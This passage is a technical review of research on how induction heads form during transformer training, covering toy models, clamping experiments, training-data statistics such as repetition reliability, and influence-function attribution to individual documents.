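The equations for b and c have the same form, so how fast each number changes depends on the product of the other two. If all three start at 0.1, then bc is 0.01 and a hardly moves. Clamping c at 1 raises bc to 0.1, and clamping both b and c at 1 raises it to 1.

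| Parts still learning | Initial speed of each | Time to reach 0.5 from 0.1 | Time to reach 0.5 from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.01 | 8.1 | 98 |
| Two | 0.1 | 1.75 | 4.1 |
| One | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

When only one part learns, the equation is da/dt = 1 − a. The gap between a and its target shrinks by the same proportion in every unit of time, so the loss falls exponentially from the start.

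When three parts learn, they rise together, each at a speed of (1 − a³)a². After 5 units of time, each part has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, but the product has only risen from 0.001 to 0.008, and the loss has only fallen from 0.499 to 0.492. At 8.1 units, each part is at 0.5 and the loss is still 0.38. 1.4 units later, each part has reached 0.9 and the loss is below 0.04. Every increase in one part speeds up the others, so the process accelerates until the product approaches 1.

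The last column of the table shows how strongly the plateau depends on the starting point. Starting ten times lower makes the wait about twelve times longer with three parts, but makes little difference with one.

The researchers proved that the point where all three parts are 0 is a saddle point. The loss surface is level there, like the middle of a mountain pass, but falls in some directions and rises in others. If all three parts move from 0 to a small number ε, their product becomes ε³ and the loss falls by only about ε³. With two parts, it would fall by about ε². For ε = 0.1, the loss falls by about 0.001 with three parts and 0.01 with two. Each additional part that has to work makes the surface near the saddle point flatter, so training takes longer to move away from it.

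The toy model also shows why the researchers clamped subcircuits instead of just measuring each one at successive checkpoints. In an ordinary run, *a* rises slowly and then fast, like everything else, so a plot of *a* alone would suggest that it develops abruptly by nature. Clamping *b* and *c* reveals that *a* can develop smoothly and that its sudden rise comes from *b* and *c*. Singh and colleagues found the same contrast in the transformer, where a checkpoint measure of copying changed suddenly, although copying developed smoothly once they had clamped the rest.

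The saddle-point result is a theorem about the toy model. Applying it to the transformer rests on a resemblance between the two models' loss curves. The resemblance is fairly specific, because clamping more parts has the same effect on the shape of the curves in both models.

### More characters and more labels

If the subcircuits are real components of learning, different changes to the task should slow down different ones. Singh and colleagues increased the number of characters and, separately, the number of labels. Both increases delayed the phase change in the full model.

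In the clamped models, adding characters made matching take longer to learn but did not slow copying, presumably because a model that has to tell more characters apart needs more precise queries and keys. With more labels, copying took much longer to learn and matching was unaffected. When the researchers clamped only the first layer and let matching and copying develop together, both changes slowed learning, and their separate effects were no longer visible.

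The researchers repeated their experiments with five random starts, and the division into three subcircuits held each time. The effect of the number of labels was slightly less consistent, since models with 15 labels sometimes learned as quickly as models with 10.

### From thousands of weights to three numbers

The product model assumes that the parts multiply. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, started instead from the equations of a simplified transformer and worked out which quantities training can change. Their task is similar. The input is N pairs of items and labels followed by a repeat of one item, and the model must give that item's label. Items, labels and position markers are random vectors of D numbers. The transformer has 28D² weights, or 114,688 when D is 64.

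They proved that 19 numbers are enough to describe all of these weights at every moment of training, whatever the model's size. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero and that each step follows the average slope of the loss over all possible data. It also assumes that the data have no preferred direction, so rotating all the item vectors together, for example, gives an equally likely dataset.

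This symmetry restricts how training can change a block of weights that compares two item vectors. Data with the sign of one coordinate reversed are just as likely as the original data, so the average gradient cannot connect that coordinate with a different one. Data with two coordinates swapped are also just as likely, so training must treat all coordinates alike. The block can therefore only be a multiple of the identity matrix, described by a single number.

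Experiments show that only three of the 19 numbers matter for the induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the repeated item match the right label, and one sends that label to the output. They correspond to the three subcircuits that Singh and colleagues found by clamping. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three numbers to change, the head formed in much the same way and slightly sooner.

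For this reduced model, they also proved how long formation takes and in what order the parts appear. The theorem further assumes, among other things, that all the vectors are at right angles to one another and that the repeated item always comes from the last pair. A part counts as having appeared when its number reaches ½. The output appears first, after a time proportional to N. Matching follows, and attention to the previous token comes last, both after times that grow with N². For long contexts, doubling the number of pairs therefore makes formation take about four times as long. Simulations agreed with this.

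The previous-token head develops last, even though the induction head depends on it. This is because attention with zero weights spreads evenly over the available positions. An untrained second layer therefore returns an average of everything in the context, which includes a little of the right label. Passing this average to the output already lowers the loss somewhat, so the output develops first.

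The first layer also returns averages before training. The average at each label includes some of the item just before it, and because a label can only attend to earlier positions, each item contributes most to the average at its own label. This gives the second layer a weak signal for matching that fades as the context gets longer. Once the output and the matching work, the first layer receives a strong training signal and improves quickly.

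The product model has no such weak initial signal, so if a, b and c all start at exactly 0, they stay at 0. In the transformer, evenly spread attention acts like a small positive starting value, and a longer context makes that value smaller. The length of the plateau therefore depends on context length, which a researcher can control, although the time in the theorem is an idealised training time that does not translate directly into tokens of text.

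### A simpler solution that gets in the way

During the plateau in the Omniglot task, the model already uses the context, but only to identify which labels are present. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studied whether such a partial solution helps or hinders the formation of the full one.

The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between a few states, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. They drew new probabilities at random for every sequence, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

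Suppose the states are a, b and c, and the sequence so far is "b a b b c a b b c a b c". There are three ways to predict the next state:

- Ignoring the sequence gives each state a probability of one third.
- Counting single tokens favours b, which makes up 6 of the 12 tokens.
- Counting pairs favours a, which followed c both times it occurred before.

Pair counting is the right method for a Markov chain. If the current state has occurred n times before, and a particular state followed it m of those times, the best estimate of the probability that this state comes next is (m + 1)/(n + k), where k is the number of states. In this example, the estimates are 3/5 for a and 1/5 each for b and c. An induction circuit can do the counting by attending to every token that followed an earlier c. Edelman and colleagues called this a statistical induction head, because it combines all the earlier cases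 instead of copying from one.

The researchers compared the model's predictions with those of the three strategies throughout training. The model began by giving all tokens equal probability, then quickly moved to counting single tokens and stayed close to that strategy for a long time. When it switched to counting pairs, the loss dropped again and the attention patterns changed to those of an induction circuit. Ten runs with different random starts went through the same stages, though at somewhat different times. A one-layer model never got past counting single tokens, even with eight times as much training.

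To test whether the single-token stage helped or hindered the model, Edelman and colleagues trained one only on chains in which every state is equally common in the long run, which makes counting single tokens useless. The model skipped the plateau, formed an induction head and still did well on ordinary chains. In a comparison run, a quarter of the data consisted of sequences in which the next state did not depend on the current one, so counting single tokens was the best strategy for those sequences.

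The comparison counted only the sequences that both models had in common, so the second model got the others as extra training. It still formed its induction head later, on average over ten runs, though its final loss was slightly lower. This is good evidence that rewarding the simpler strategy delays the better one. Singh and colleagues did not run a comparable test, so it is unknown whether the same holds for the 50% plateau in their task.

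Edelman and colleagues also analysed a simplified model mathematically, for chains with two states. They proved that the first step of training pushes the second layer towards matching identical states, by strengthening the right connections about four times as much as the wrong ones. In that step, the first layer learns nothing useful about the previous token and instead favours the current one. The previous position becomes dominant only in the second step. The second layer therefore learns before the first, as in the theorem of Muşat and colleagues, which covers a different task and model.

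The analysis unexpectedly predicted that, on its way to the solution, the first layer would also strengthen its attention to tokens three, five and seven places back, although only the previous token is useful. The researchers then found this alternating pattern in full transformers shortly before the second drop in loss. Since nothing in the task rewards the pattern directly, its appearance is fairly strong evidence that the simplified mathematics captures something about how real transformers learn. The evidence that the second layer leads was less clear in the full transformers than in the stripped-down model.

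The two explanations of the plateau, the product of weak parts and the simpler solution, are compatible. The simpler solution determines how low the loss is during the plateau, and the plateau's length depends on how weak the signal for the missing parts is. The mathematics of the Markov task suggests one way the two interact: while the second layer is still poor at matching, training pushes the first layer towards the simpler solution instead of towards the previous token.

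### A transition in the amount of data

All of these accounts concern a single model as it trains. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, instead compared models after training each on a different amount of data. They studied only the first half of the induction circuit, using a one-layer model that had to output the previous token at every position. Their "copy head" is therefore a previous-token head, unrelated to the copying subcircuit of Singh and colleagues.

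Their Bayesian theory assigns each attention pattern a probability based on how well it fits the training data and how many weight settings produce it. Many settings lead to evenly spread attention, so that pattern is the most probable when data are scarce. As training sequences increase, the fit to the data counts for more, and eventually attention to the previous token becomes more probable.

With standard softmax attention, the two patterns are separate peaks in the probability, with less probable mixtures between them. At a critical amount of data, the other peak becomes the highest, and the best solution jumps to it. Physicists call this a first-order transition, as when ice melts. In the experiments, the loss dropped abruptly at about 300 training sequences. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, the model first began to attend to all positions equally and then shifted gradually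 towards the previous token.

Lavie and colleagues derived these results using approximations that suit very wide models, so the results are less rigorous than the theorems about simplified transformers. But their predictions of the critical amount of data agreed well with trained networks over a range of sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes.

In this theory, a single subcircuit changes abruptly on its own, whereas in the clamping experiments, subcircuits developed smoothly once the others were in place. The two findings may be compatible because the theory describes how the final attention pattern depends on the amount of data, while the experiments tracked development during training. For any fixed amount of data, a model might approach its final pattern smoothly, even if that pattern would be very different with slightly more data. The clamping experiments also never isolated the previous-token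 layer, so they can't be compared directly with the theory.

Lavie and colleagues point out that a formula for how formation time grows with context length cannot show whether a change is a true phase transition, since a gradual change could follow the same formula. They also argue that the jump under softmax attention comes without warning, but this claim is about models trained on increasing amounts of data. Progress can still be hidden within a single training run. In the product model, for example, every part doubles in strength before the loss has fallen by 2%.

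### What the toy tasks leave out

In the Omniglot task, the model makes one prediction per sequence and must find the matching item to make it reliably. Most predictions in ordinary text do not depend on repetition. A language model is also learning grammar, common phrases and facts, and any of these could affect when the parts of the induction circuit develop.

A previous-token head is also more useful in text, where it can help a model predict the next token from the last two without any induction head. In the Omniglot task it has no such independent use, because only the final answer counts. A language model may therefore have a reason to form previous-token heads early. If so, the order that Muşat and colleagues proved for their model need not hold.

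In toy tasks, items and labels are separate, but in text any token can serve as either. A larger vocabulary could make matching and copying harder. Singh and colleagues suggested that large vocabularies may delay induction heads by making copying harder, but they tested this with at most a few dozen labels and not in a language model.

The toy tasks also guarantee that the context contains useful evidence. Every Omniglot query has a match, and every Markov sequence follows fixed probabilities throughout. In text, a word may not recur for hundreds of tokens, and when it does, a different word may follow. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports that the formation of induction heads also depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens repeat and how reliably one token predicts the other.

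## Which statistics of the training data make induction heads form

Copying from the context is only sometimes useful in ordinary text, unlike in the toy tasks, so whether induction heads form should depend on how much copying helps predict the text. Researchers have varied features of the data separately to find out which ones matter.

### Memorising or copying

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, built a task from the Omniglot characters, as Singh and colleagues later did, but kept each character's label the same throughout training. The model was given eight labelled drawings and had to label a ninth. It could do this either by memorising the labels in its weights or by looking for the same character in the context.

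To find out which method a model had learned, the researchers tested it on characters it had never seen, with new labels in every sequence, so it could learn the labels only from the context. They separately tested it on familiar characters that did not occur in the context, which it could label only from memory.

Models relied more on context when more of the training sequences were "bursty", meaning that the character in question appeared three times among the eight examples. They also relied on it more when the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer and harder to memorise. Neither property was enough alone. Recurrent networks, an older architecture, never learned to use the context, even with the same data and number of parameters.

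When all characters were equally common, the models used context but did not memorise. In a Zipfian distribution, a few items are very common and most are rare. With a Zipf exponent of 1, the tenth most common item appears a tenth as often as the most common one, which is roughly the pattern of words in natural languages. Models trained on data with this exponent memorised the common characters and still used context for new ones. Models trained on steeper distributions lost the ability to use context.

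Chan and colleagues measured only behaviour. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced their main results in a network with two single-head attention layers followed by a small classifier. Accuracy on new classes jumped just as the two heads took on the attention patterns of an induction circuit. Reddy then replaced both attention layers with a simplified circuit with only two adjustable numbers, and the data still had the same effects. This is good evidence that, in this task, the data affect in-context learning through the induction head.

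One explanation Reddy offers is that memorising and copying both reduce the same loss, so whichever brings it close to zero first leaves little training signal for the other to develop. Many rare classes slow memorisation, and bursty sequences speed up copying.

Reddy also found that a simpler strategy can help an induction head form. During the plateau, the network learned to choose at random among the labels in the context. When every possible label appeared in every sequence, this strategy was no better than guessing among all labels, and only two of six runs learned to copy the right label. In Reddy's simplified equations, guessing among the context labels trains the output stage, which the induction head also needs. In the Markov task of Edelman and colleagues, however, the simpler strategy delayed the induction head, so the effect depends on the task.

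### Predicting when induction heads form in ordinary text

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Tatsuya Aoyama, Ethan Wilcox and Nathan Schneider of Georgetown University studied language models instead of classifiers. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text from the CC100 collection. They varied the batch size (the number of texts in each training step) and the context size (the number of tokens in each text) across runs.

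At each checkpoint, they recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head. They fitted three straight segments to the resulting curve and took the first bend as the point of formation. After adding six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, they had 35 models in which induction heads formed. The best fit was

U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here U is the number of training steps before induction heads begin to form, B is the batch size, C is the context size, and T is a constant equal to e^13.26 (about 574,000).

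The Pythia models had a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048. Since 1,024^0.37 is about 13 and 2,048^0.62 is about 113, the equation gives 574,000 / (13 × 113), or about 390 steps. Each step covers 1,024 × 2,048 tokens, so 390 steps is about 0.82 billion tokens.

Aoyama and colleagues ran six other configurations from three random starts each. The paper reports the averages as logarithms, and the observed values below assume that these are to base 10:

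| Batch size | Context size | Steps predicted by the equation | Steps observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

With a larger batch, induction heads form after fewer steps but more tokens. According to the equation, doubling the batch size reduces the steps needed by 23% and increases the tokens needed by 55%. In the table, induction heads begin to form after about 21 million tokens in the first configuration and about 430 million in the last.

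The researchers report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This correlation overstates the equation's accuracy, because both numbers are a count of steps multiplied by the same B × C, which varies greatly between runs. A harder test is to predict the number of steps for models left out of the fit. The equation explained 77% to 93% of the variation (in logarithms) in that test, which is still good for a formula with two inputs.

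It is less reliable at the edges of the range. At a batch size of 16, increasing the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should reduce the number of steps by 35%, but the observed reduction was about 11%.

The equation also leaves out the learning rate. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about a million tokens per step. If their texts were between 512 and 8,192 tokens long, the equation predicts that induction heads form after 0.4 to 0.75 billion tokens, but the phase change came at 1 to 3 billion, possibly because the learning rate rose for the first 1.5 billion tokens. In Aoyama and colleagues' runs, the learning rate peaked after about 10 million tokens.

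### Why model size does not appear in the equation

Including parameter count did not improve the prediction. Its estimated effect was almost exactly zero, and the 95% confidence interval for a tenfold increase in size ranged from forming induction heads about 26% earlier to about 33% later. The models had between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The six Pythia models are especially informative because they differ in size but share the same batch and context sizes.

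This supports Olsson and colleagues' observation that induction heads form at roughly the same point in training in large and small models. Researchers can therefore use a small model to estimate when induction heads will form in a larger one trained with the same settings. The largest models in use today are far bigger than any in the study, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation.

### How often text repeats, and how reliably

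Batch size and context size are training choices, and the equation applies only if induction heads form. In the web text, they did not form when the context was 16 tokens or shorter. More than 95% of pieces of text that short contain no repeated bigram (a pair of adjacent tokens).

To separate the effect of repetition from that of context size, the researchers cut the text into 64-token pieces and selected pieces to control the share that contained at least one repeated bigram. A higher share made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply and end higher. When only 30% of the pieces contained a repeated bigram, no induction head formed.

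For finer control, they defined two statistics. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same text. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. Take this text, with each word as one token:

"the red boat passed the red house near the lake"

Three of the ten tokens are repeats (the second "the", the second "red" and the third "the"), so the frequency is 0.3. The second "the" is followed by "red", as the first was. The second "red" is followed by "house" instead of "boat", and the third "the" is followed by "lake" instead of "red". One of the three repeats keeps its continuation, so the reliability is one third.

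Aoyama and colleagues then generated semi-natural text. They counted how often each token follows each other token in CC100 and drew new 64-token sequences from these probabilities, using a vocabulary of 10,000. In the second half of each sequence, they forced the frequency and reliability to chosen values. They trained 60 models on different combinations and found a fairly sharp boundary between data that produced induction heads and data that did not:

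reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

On this line, the fitted formula gives the best head a prefix-matching score of 0.5. Induction heads usually form above it. The reliability needed to reach the line rises from 0.16 at a frequency of 0.9 to 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 and 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01.

Whether induction heads form depends more on reliability (how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before) than on frequency (how often tokens repeat). With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, 9% of tokens start a repeated bigram. Swapping the two values also gives 9%, but induction heads formed only in the first case. With a reliability of 0.1, a head that copied after every repeated token would be wrong nine times out of ten.

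The boundary does not apply directly to natural text. In 64-token pieces of CC100, the average frequency is about 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07, far below the 0.30 that the formula requires. Yet induction heads formed in models trained on such pieces (first row of the table above).

A likely reason is that averages don't show how repetition is distributed. In real text, the parts of a rare name follow each other almost every time, while "the" is followed by something different nearly every time. A head can learn from the names even if the average is low. The semi-natural text has the same reliability for every token, and the researchers leave open whether that is a reasonable way to imitate language.

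### What matters near the boundary

In a further experiment, Aoyama and colleagues used artificial token probabilities with no basis in real text. They varied three properties. The first was local dependency, meaning that the current token affects which token is likely to come next. They also varied whether tokens fell into categories with similar continuations, somewhat like nouns and verbs, and whether the overall distribution of tokens was uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian. These were the results by prefix-matching score:

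| Token probabilities | Frequency 0.1, reliability 0.1 | Frequency 0.1, reliability 0.3 | Frequency 0.9, reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No local dependency | No induction heads | No induction heads | No induction heads |
| Local dependency, Zipfian, with categories | No induction heads | Induction heads | Induction heads |
| Local dependency, all other combinations | No induction heads | No induction heads | Induction heads |

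Far from the boundary, repetition determines whether induction heads form, as long as there is some local dependency. Near the boundary, a Zipfian distribution and categories can together change whether they form. The researchers had expected categories to help because some induction heads match words by type, not only by exact token.

The top row is less certain than it looks. In models trained on some highly repetitive data without local dependency, no head had a high prefix-matching score, but the models still completed repeated bigrams, and some heads contributed to the right answer. These models may copy in a different way that the prefix-matching score doesn't detect.

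These experiments refine the account by Chan and colleagues, whose bursty sequences raised frequency and reliability together because a character always kept its label. Varying the two separately shows that reliability matters more. The experiments also suggest a different role for skewed data. In the classification task, in-context learning was strongest when characters were equally common, and a Zipfian distribution helped by letting memorisation develop alongside in-context learning. In the artificial text, a Zipfian distribution helped induction heads form, but only near the boundary.

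### Repetition, context length and speed

In the equation for natural text, induction heads form in fewer steps when the context is longer. The theorem of Muşat and colleagues gives the opposite result, that formation time grows as the square of the context length. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, also found that longer contexts slow learning. Their task is also to complete a pair from a list, but the pairs are keys and values instead of items and labels. Doubling the number of pairs made the plateau about 4.8 times longer, and doubling the vocabulary made it about 1.7 times longer.

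The difference probably comes from the tasks. In the list task, the model makes one prediction per sequence, so a longer list adds distractors but no more predictions to learn from. In language modelling, the model predicts at every position, so a longer text gives it more predictions to learn from in each step, as well as more repeated bigrams. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these advantages level off, and that the difficulty of searching a longer text then outweighs them. With a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, they saw signs that the longest contexts delayed formation, but they could not confirm the cause.

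Zucchet and colleagues also found that repetition speeds up learning. The model learned up to four times faster when the key it was asked about appeared several times in the list, and up to twice as fast when it was asked about two particular keys more often throughout training. Both gains appeared in tests on lists without repetition.

Their mathematical analysis of a simpler task suggests why repetition within a sequence helps. An untrained head attends evenly to every position, so an item that occurs four times receives four times as much attention from the start, and the plateau is about a quarter as long. But with too much repetition, the models learned the shortcut of choosing the most frequent value in the list, which fails when every key occurs only once.

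In natural text, Aoyama and colleagues found no clear effect of repetition on when induction heads form. This is only weak evidence against a speed-up, because they compared few settings and recorded whether a piece of text contained any repeated bigram, not how many. Induction heads tended to form earlier with more repetition, but this could have been due to chance.

### What kind of cause a data statistic is

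Repetition in the training data is a cause of induction heads. When researchers changed the repetition but kept the architecture and training method the same, this determined whether the heads formed. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) similarly sped up, delayed or prevented the induction circuit in a 3-million-parameter language model by changing how much weight particular tokens had in training. But the effect depends on the architecture, since a standard one-layer transformer cannot form the circuit.

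A statistic that encourages induction heads does not determine how much the finished model will rely on them. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed snippets into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. Each snippet was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again. In the two smaller models, strong induction heads appeared in earlier layers than in models trained only on natural text. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had stronger induction heads.

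The snippets did not reliably improve few-shot accuracy. On a set of simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or picking an item from a list, the largest model did clearly better when trained without them. Ablating the strongest induction heads reduced accuracy on these tasks by 19.5% in the model trained without snippets and by 14.5% in the model trained with them. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets created redundant heads. The snippets also replaced some natural text, and the loss of that text may partly explain the lower accuracy.

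Data statistics are most useful for predicting what happens across many runs. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six configurations from three random starts each, and the number of steps before induction heads formed typically varied by no more than about 16% within a configuration. Their measure is the highest score of any head, so two runs can get the same result even if different heads become induction heads.

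The statistics of the training data can't predict which head becomes an induction head. If two heads in the same layer exchange all their weights, the model computes the same function, so the text can't favour either head. Small differences in the random starting weights must therefore determine which one it is, and such differences may have given Head 3 its lead in the model of Singh and colleagues. Frequency and reliability are also averages over the whole training set, so they don't identify which individual documents pushed the weights towards an induction circuit.

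## Tracing the formation of induction heads to particular training documents

A researcher could test whether a document helped an induction head form by retraining the model without it. But even in a small Pythia model, the heads form while the model trains on about a million pieces of text, far too many to retrain without each one. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, estimate what such retraining would show. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) adapted the technique to single attention heads, then checked the estimates by retraining models.

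### How an influence function works

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its loss on a number x is ½(w − x)². If the training data are 1, 2 and 6, the average loss is lowest at w = 3. The gradient of the loss on 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 there, so increasing the importance of 6 would push w upwards. The predicted shift per unit of extra importance is minus this gradient divided by the curvature of the average loss. The curvature is 1, so the predicted shift is 3.

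Duplicating the 6 adds 1/3 to its weight, because each of the three numbers has a weight of 1/3. The estimate is therefore w = 4, whereas retraining on 1, 2, 6 and 6 gives 3.75. The estimated change has the right direction and roughly the right size, and the estimate gets more accurate as the change in the data gets smaller.

The calculation for a network has the same form. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss on a training sample z changes with each weight. The Hessian H is a table of curvatures of the average loss, with an entry for every pair of weights. At the minimum, the average gradient is zero. Extra importance ε for sample z adds a gradient of ε∇L(z), and the weights shift by Δθ until the curvature cancels it:

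HΔθ + ε∇L(z) = 0

The shift per unit of importance is therefore −H⁻¹∇L(z). Multiplying it by the gradient of any quantity f that depends on the weights, such as the loss on a test sentence, gives the influence of z on f:

influence of z on f = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This derivation assumes that the weights are at a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Neither is true of a network partway through training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that classical influence functions are strictly undefined for such networks. In practice, these functions need an artificial damping term to work, especially at the intermediate checkpoints that matter for studying how induction heads form. It is safest to treat the scores as a ranking that still needs to be tested.

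### Restricting the calculation to one head

Chen and colleagues made two changes. They counted only the weights of one head, h, and they replaced the test loss with a probe of what that head does:

I(z) = −∇ₕf(θ)ᵀ Hₕ⁻¹ ∇ₕL(z)

- ∇ₕL(z) is the gradient of the ordinary training loss on sample z, for the head's own weights only.
- Hₕ⁻¹ converts that gradient into an estimated shift of those weights, allowing for the curvature.
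- ∇ₕf(θ) is the gradient of the probe, which converts the shift into a change in the head's behaviour.
- The minus sign is there because training moves weights against the gradient. A positive score means that more training on z should strengthen the behaviour.

The probe for an induction head uses repeated blocks of random tokens. Wherever the current token has occurred before, the probe measures how much the head's output adds directly to the score of the token that followed the previous occurrence. The probe for a previous-token head measures the head's average attention to the preceding token in random text.

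Even for one head, the Hessian is large. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, a head's query and key matrices contain 8,192 weights, so their Hessian has about 67 million entries. The researchers approximated it with EK-FAC, which uses two much smaller tables, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how its gradients do. They calculated one score for the query and key matrices jointly, because attention depends on their product, and separate scores for the value and output matrices, then added the three.

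A document might also help an induction head indirectly, by strengthening the previous-token head it depends on, but the score doesn't measure this. Chen and colleagues accept this limitation because tracing influence through the whole circuit would make it hard to tell which head a document had affected. The score could miss a substantial effect, since the parts of the circuit sped up one another's development in the clamping experiments.

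### Retraining with documents deleted or duplicated

The researchers trained Pythia models of four sizes from scratch, saving checkpoints more often than the public versions do. In each model, they chose one strong induction head and scored every sample from the period in which it formed:

| Parameters | Training steps covered | Samples scored | Top samples duplicated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
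| 14 million | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 9.8% |
| 31 million | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 9.8% |
| 70 million | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 9.8% |
| 160 million | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 | 12.2% |

In one set of runs, the researchers deleted the top-ranked samples by blocking their gradients, so the model learned nothing from them. They deleted 80,000 samples in the largest model and kept deletions below 10% at every model size. In another set, they inserted extra copies of the top samples at a chosen step. Control runs did the same with equal numbers of random samples.

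Deleting the top-ranked samples delayed or suppressed the induction head in all four models, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Deleting or duplicating random samples had little effect. The same procedure worked for previous-token heads. These results are strong evidence that the ranking identifies documents that affect formation, despite the theoretical weaknesses of influence functions.

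Chen and colleagues describe the samples as both necessary and sufficient, which is too strong. The heads still formed without them, but later, and the duplicates were always added to a full supply of ordinary text.

Repeated word pairs are already known to matter, so the researchers tested whether the method was finding anything more. They built a control set that matched the top-ranked samples in repeated pairs and triples of tokens, source, and predictability. The top-ranked samples still had a larger effect than the controls. Samples chosen with the full probe also had a larger effect than samples chosen by a version that considered only where the head attends. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that copying is a separate part of what has to be learned.

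Samples chosen for one induction head also affected the others. The researchers scored the top 100,000 samples for every head in the 14-million-parameter model, and the scores were about ten times higher for induction heads than for most other heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, the interventions weakened some heads and strengthened others, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. So the documents seem to promote induction in general, while other factors determine which heads carry it out.

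### What the influential documents contain

Many of the top samples for the 14-million-parameter model hardly look like language. One is an XML file of colour settings in which a long encoded string recurs after each colour name with only a few characters changed. Another is a database listing that repeats a university's name and web address in every row. Others include a page of LaTeX about topological spaces, PHP code that repeatedly uses the same variable, and a text that consists of "Aczg" over and over.

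These files are probably influential partly because copying is the only good way to predict them. Grammar and general knowledge help predict a repeated phrase in a novel, but not an encoded string. The files also contain many repeats that continue in the same way, a property Aoyama and colleagues called reliability.

To test whether structure was enough without the original content, Chen and colleagues gave the top 2,000 samples to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. It extracted about 900 templates from them and wrote programs that generated new text to fit. The researchers inserted this synthetic text shortly before or during the period of formation and compared head scores at the end of that period:

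| Model | Synthetic samples inserted | Score without them | Score with them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31 million | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160 million | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

These gains measure how far the head had developed by a fixed step, so they probably reflect faster formation more than a lasting difference. The templates behind them all came from the smallest model's top samples. Templates from the 160-million-parameter model's own samples raised that model's score by only 2.6%. The researchers infer that the useful structures are the same at every model size, although one comparison isn't enough to show that small models are generally the better source of templates.

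In the smallest model, synthetic text worked better than the real top samples up to 50,000 insertions, but the real samples worked better at 100,000. The researchers suggest that the templates had run out of variety by then. Adding influential samples did not noticeably harm general language modelling or factual recall in the three models they checked.

The researchers also traced induction heads in OLMo-2, an open family of language models, at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The top samples included alphabetical word lists, tables of monthly figures and a list of misspellings of a medicine's name. In many of these, a format repeats while the words change. But the researchers did not retrain models at these sizes, so they have not tested whether such documents affect the heads.

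### Why a few strong documents do not decide the outcome

Influence is very uneven across samples. In the 14-million-parameter model, the top 10% account for up to half of the total positive influence. One might expect the head to depend on a small number of crucial documents, perhaps ones that arrived just before the phase change. Several results count against this:

- The influential samples are spread evenly over the period studied, with no cluster before the head forms.
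- Influential samples from steps 1,000–1,100, 1,300–1,400 or 1,900–2,000 all worked when the researchers substituted them for the ones at steps 1,400–1,500.
- The induction score still rose considerably when they blocked the gradients of 95% of all samples.
- Runs with deletions and runs with duplications eventually reached similar scores.

These results are compatible with influence being concentrated in a small share of documents, because the total supply is very large. Each training step uses 1,024 samples, about 100 of them in the top 10%. The researchers removed 95% of the samples at random, which left about 50 per step, including about five from the top 10%. The model therefore had less text to learn from, in the same mixture.

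Deleting the top 10% changes the mixture, but the other 90% still contains at least half of the positive influence. Until a model has an induction head, it makes avoidable errors on all the remaining repeated text, and those errors keep pushing the weights in the same direction. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that formation is a collective effect of the training data and that influential samples mainly change its speed. A steady push can still produce a sudden change, as it does in the product model.

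Two of the results are less informative than they seem. The published algorithm scores every sample at a single set of weights, so the scores will be evenly spread if the training text is in random order. The even spread rules out a burst of unusual data as the trigger, but it can't show whether a document's effect depends on when the model reads it. The similar final scores are also unsurprising, since the researchers blocked samples only while the heads were forming, and a deletion run that continued past that period would get ordinary data again.

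### The same data at different times

To test the effect of timing, Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter transformer for 15,000 steps. During one 500-step window in each run, they gave four times the usual weight to tokens that completed a repeated pair. All the runs had the same initial weights and data order.

Without extra weight, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. The extra weight always went to the same kind of token, but its effect depended on when it was applied. In windows within the first 1,500 steps, it delayed induction heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500, it made little difference to the timing. In the windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000, it made the heads form sooner, as early as step 5,000. This evidence comes from a single random start.

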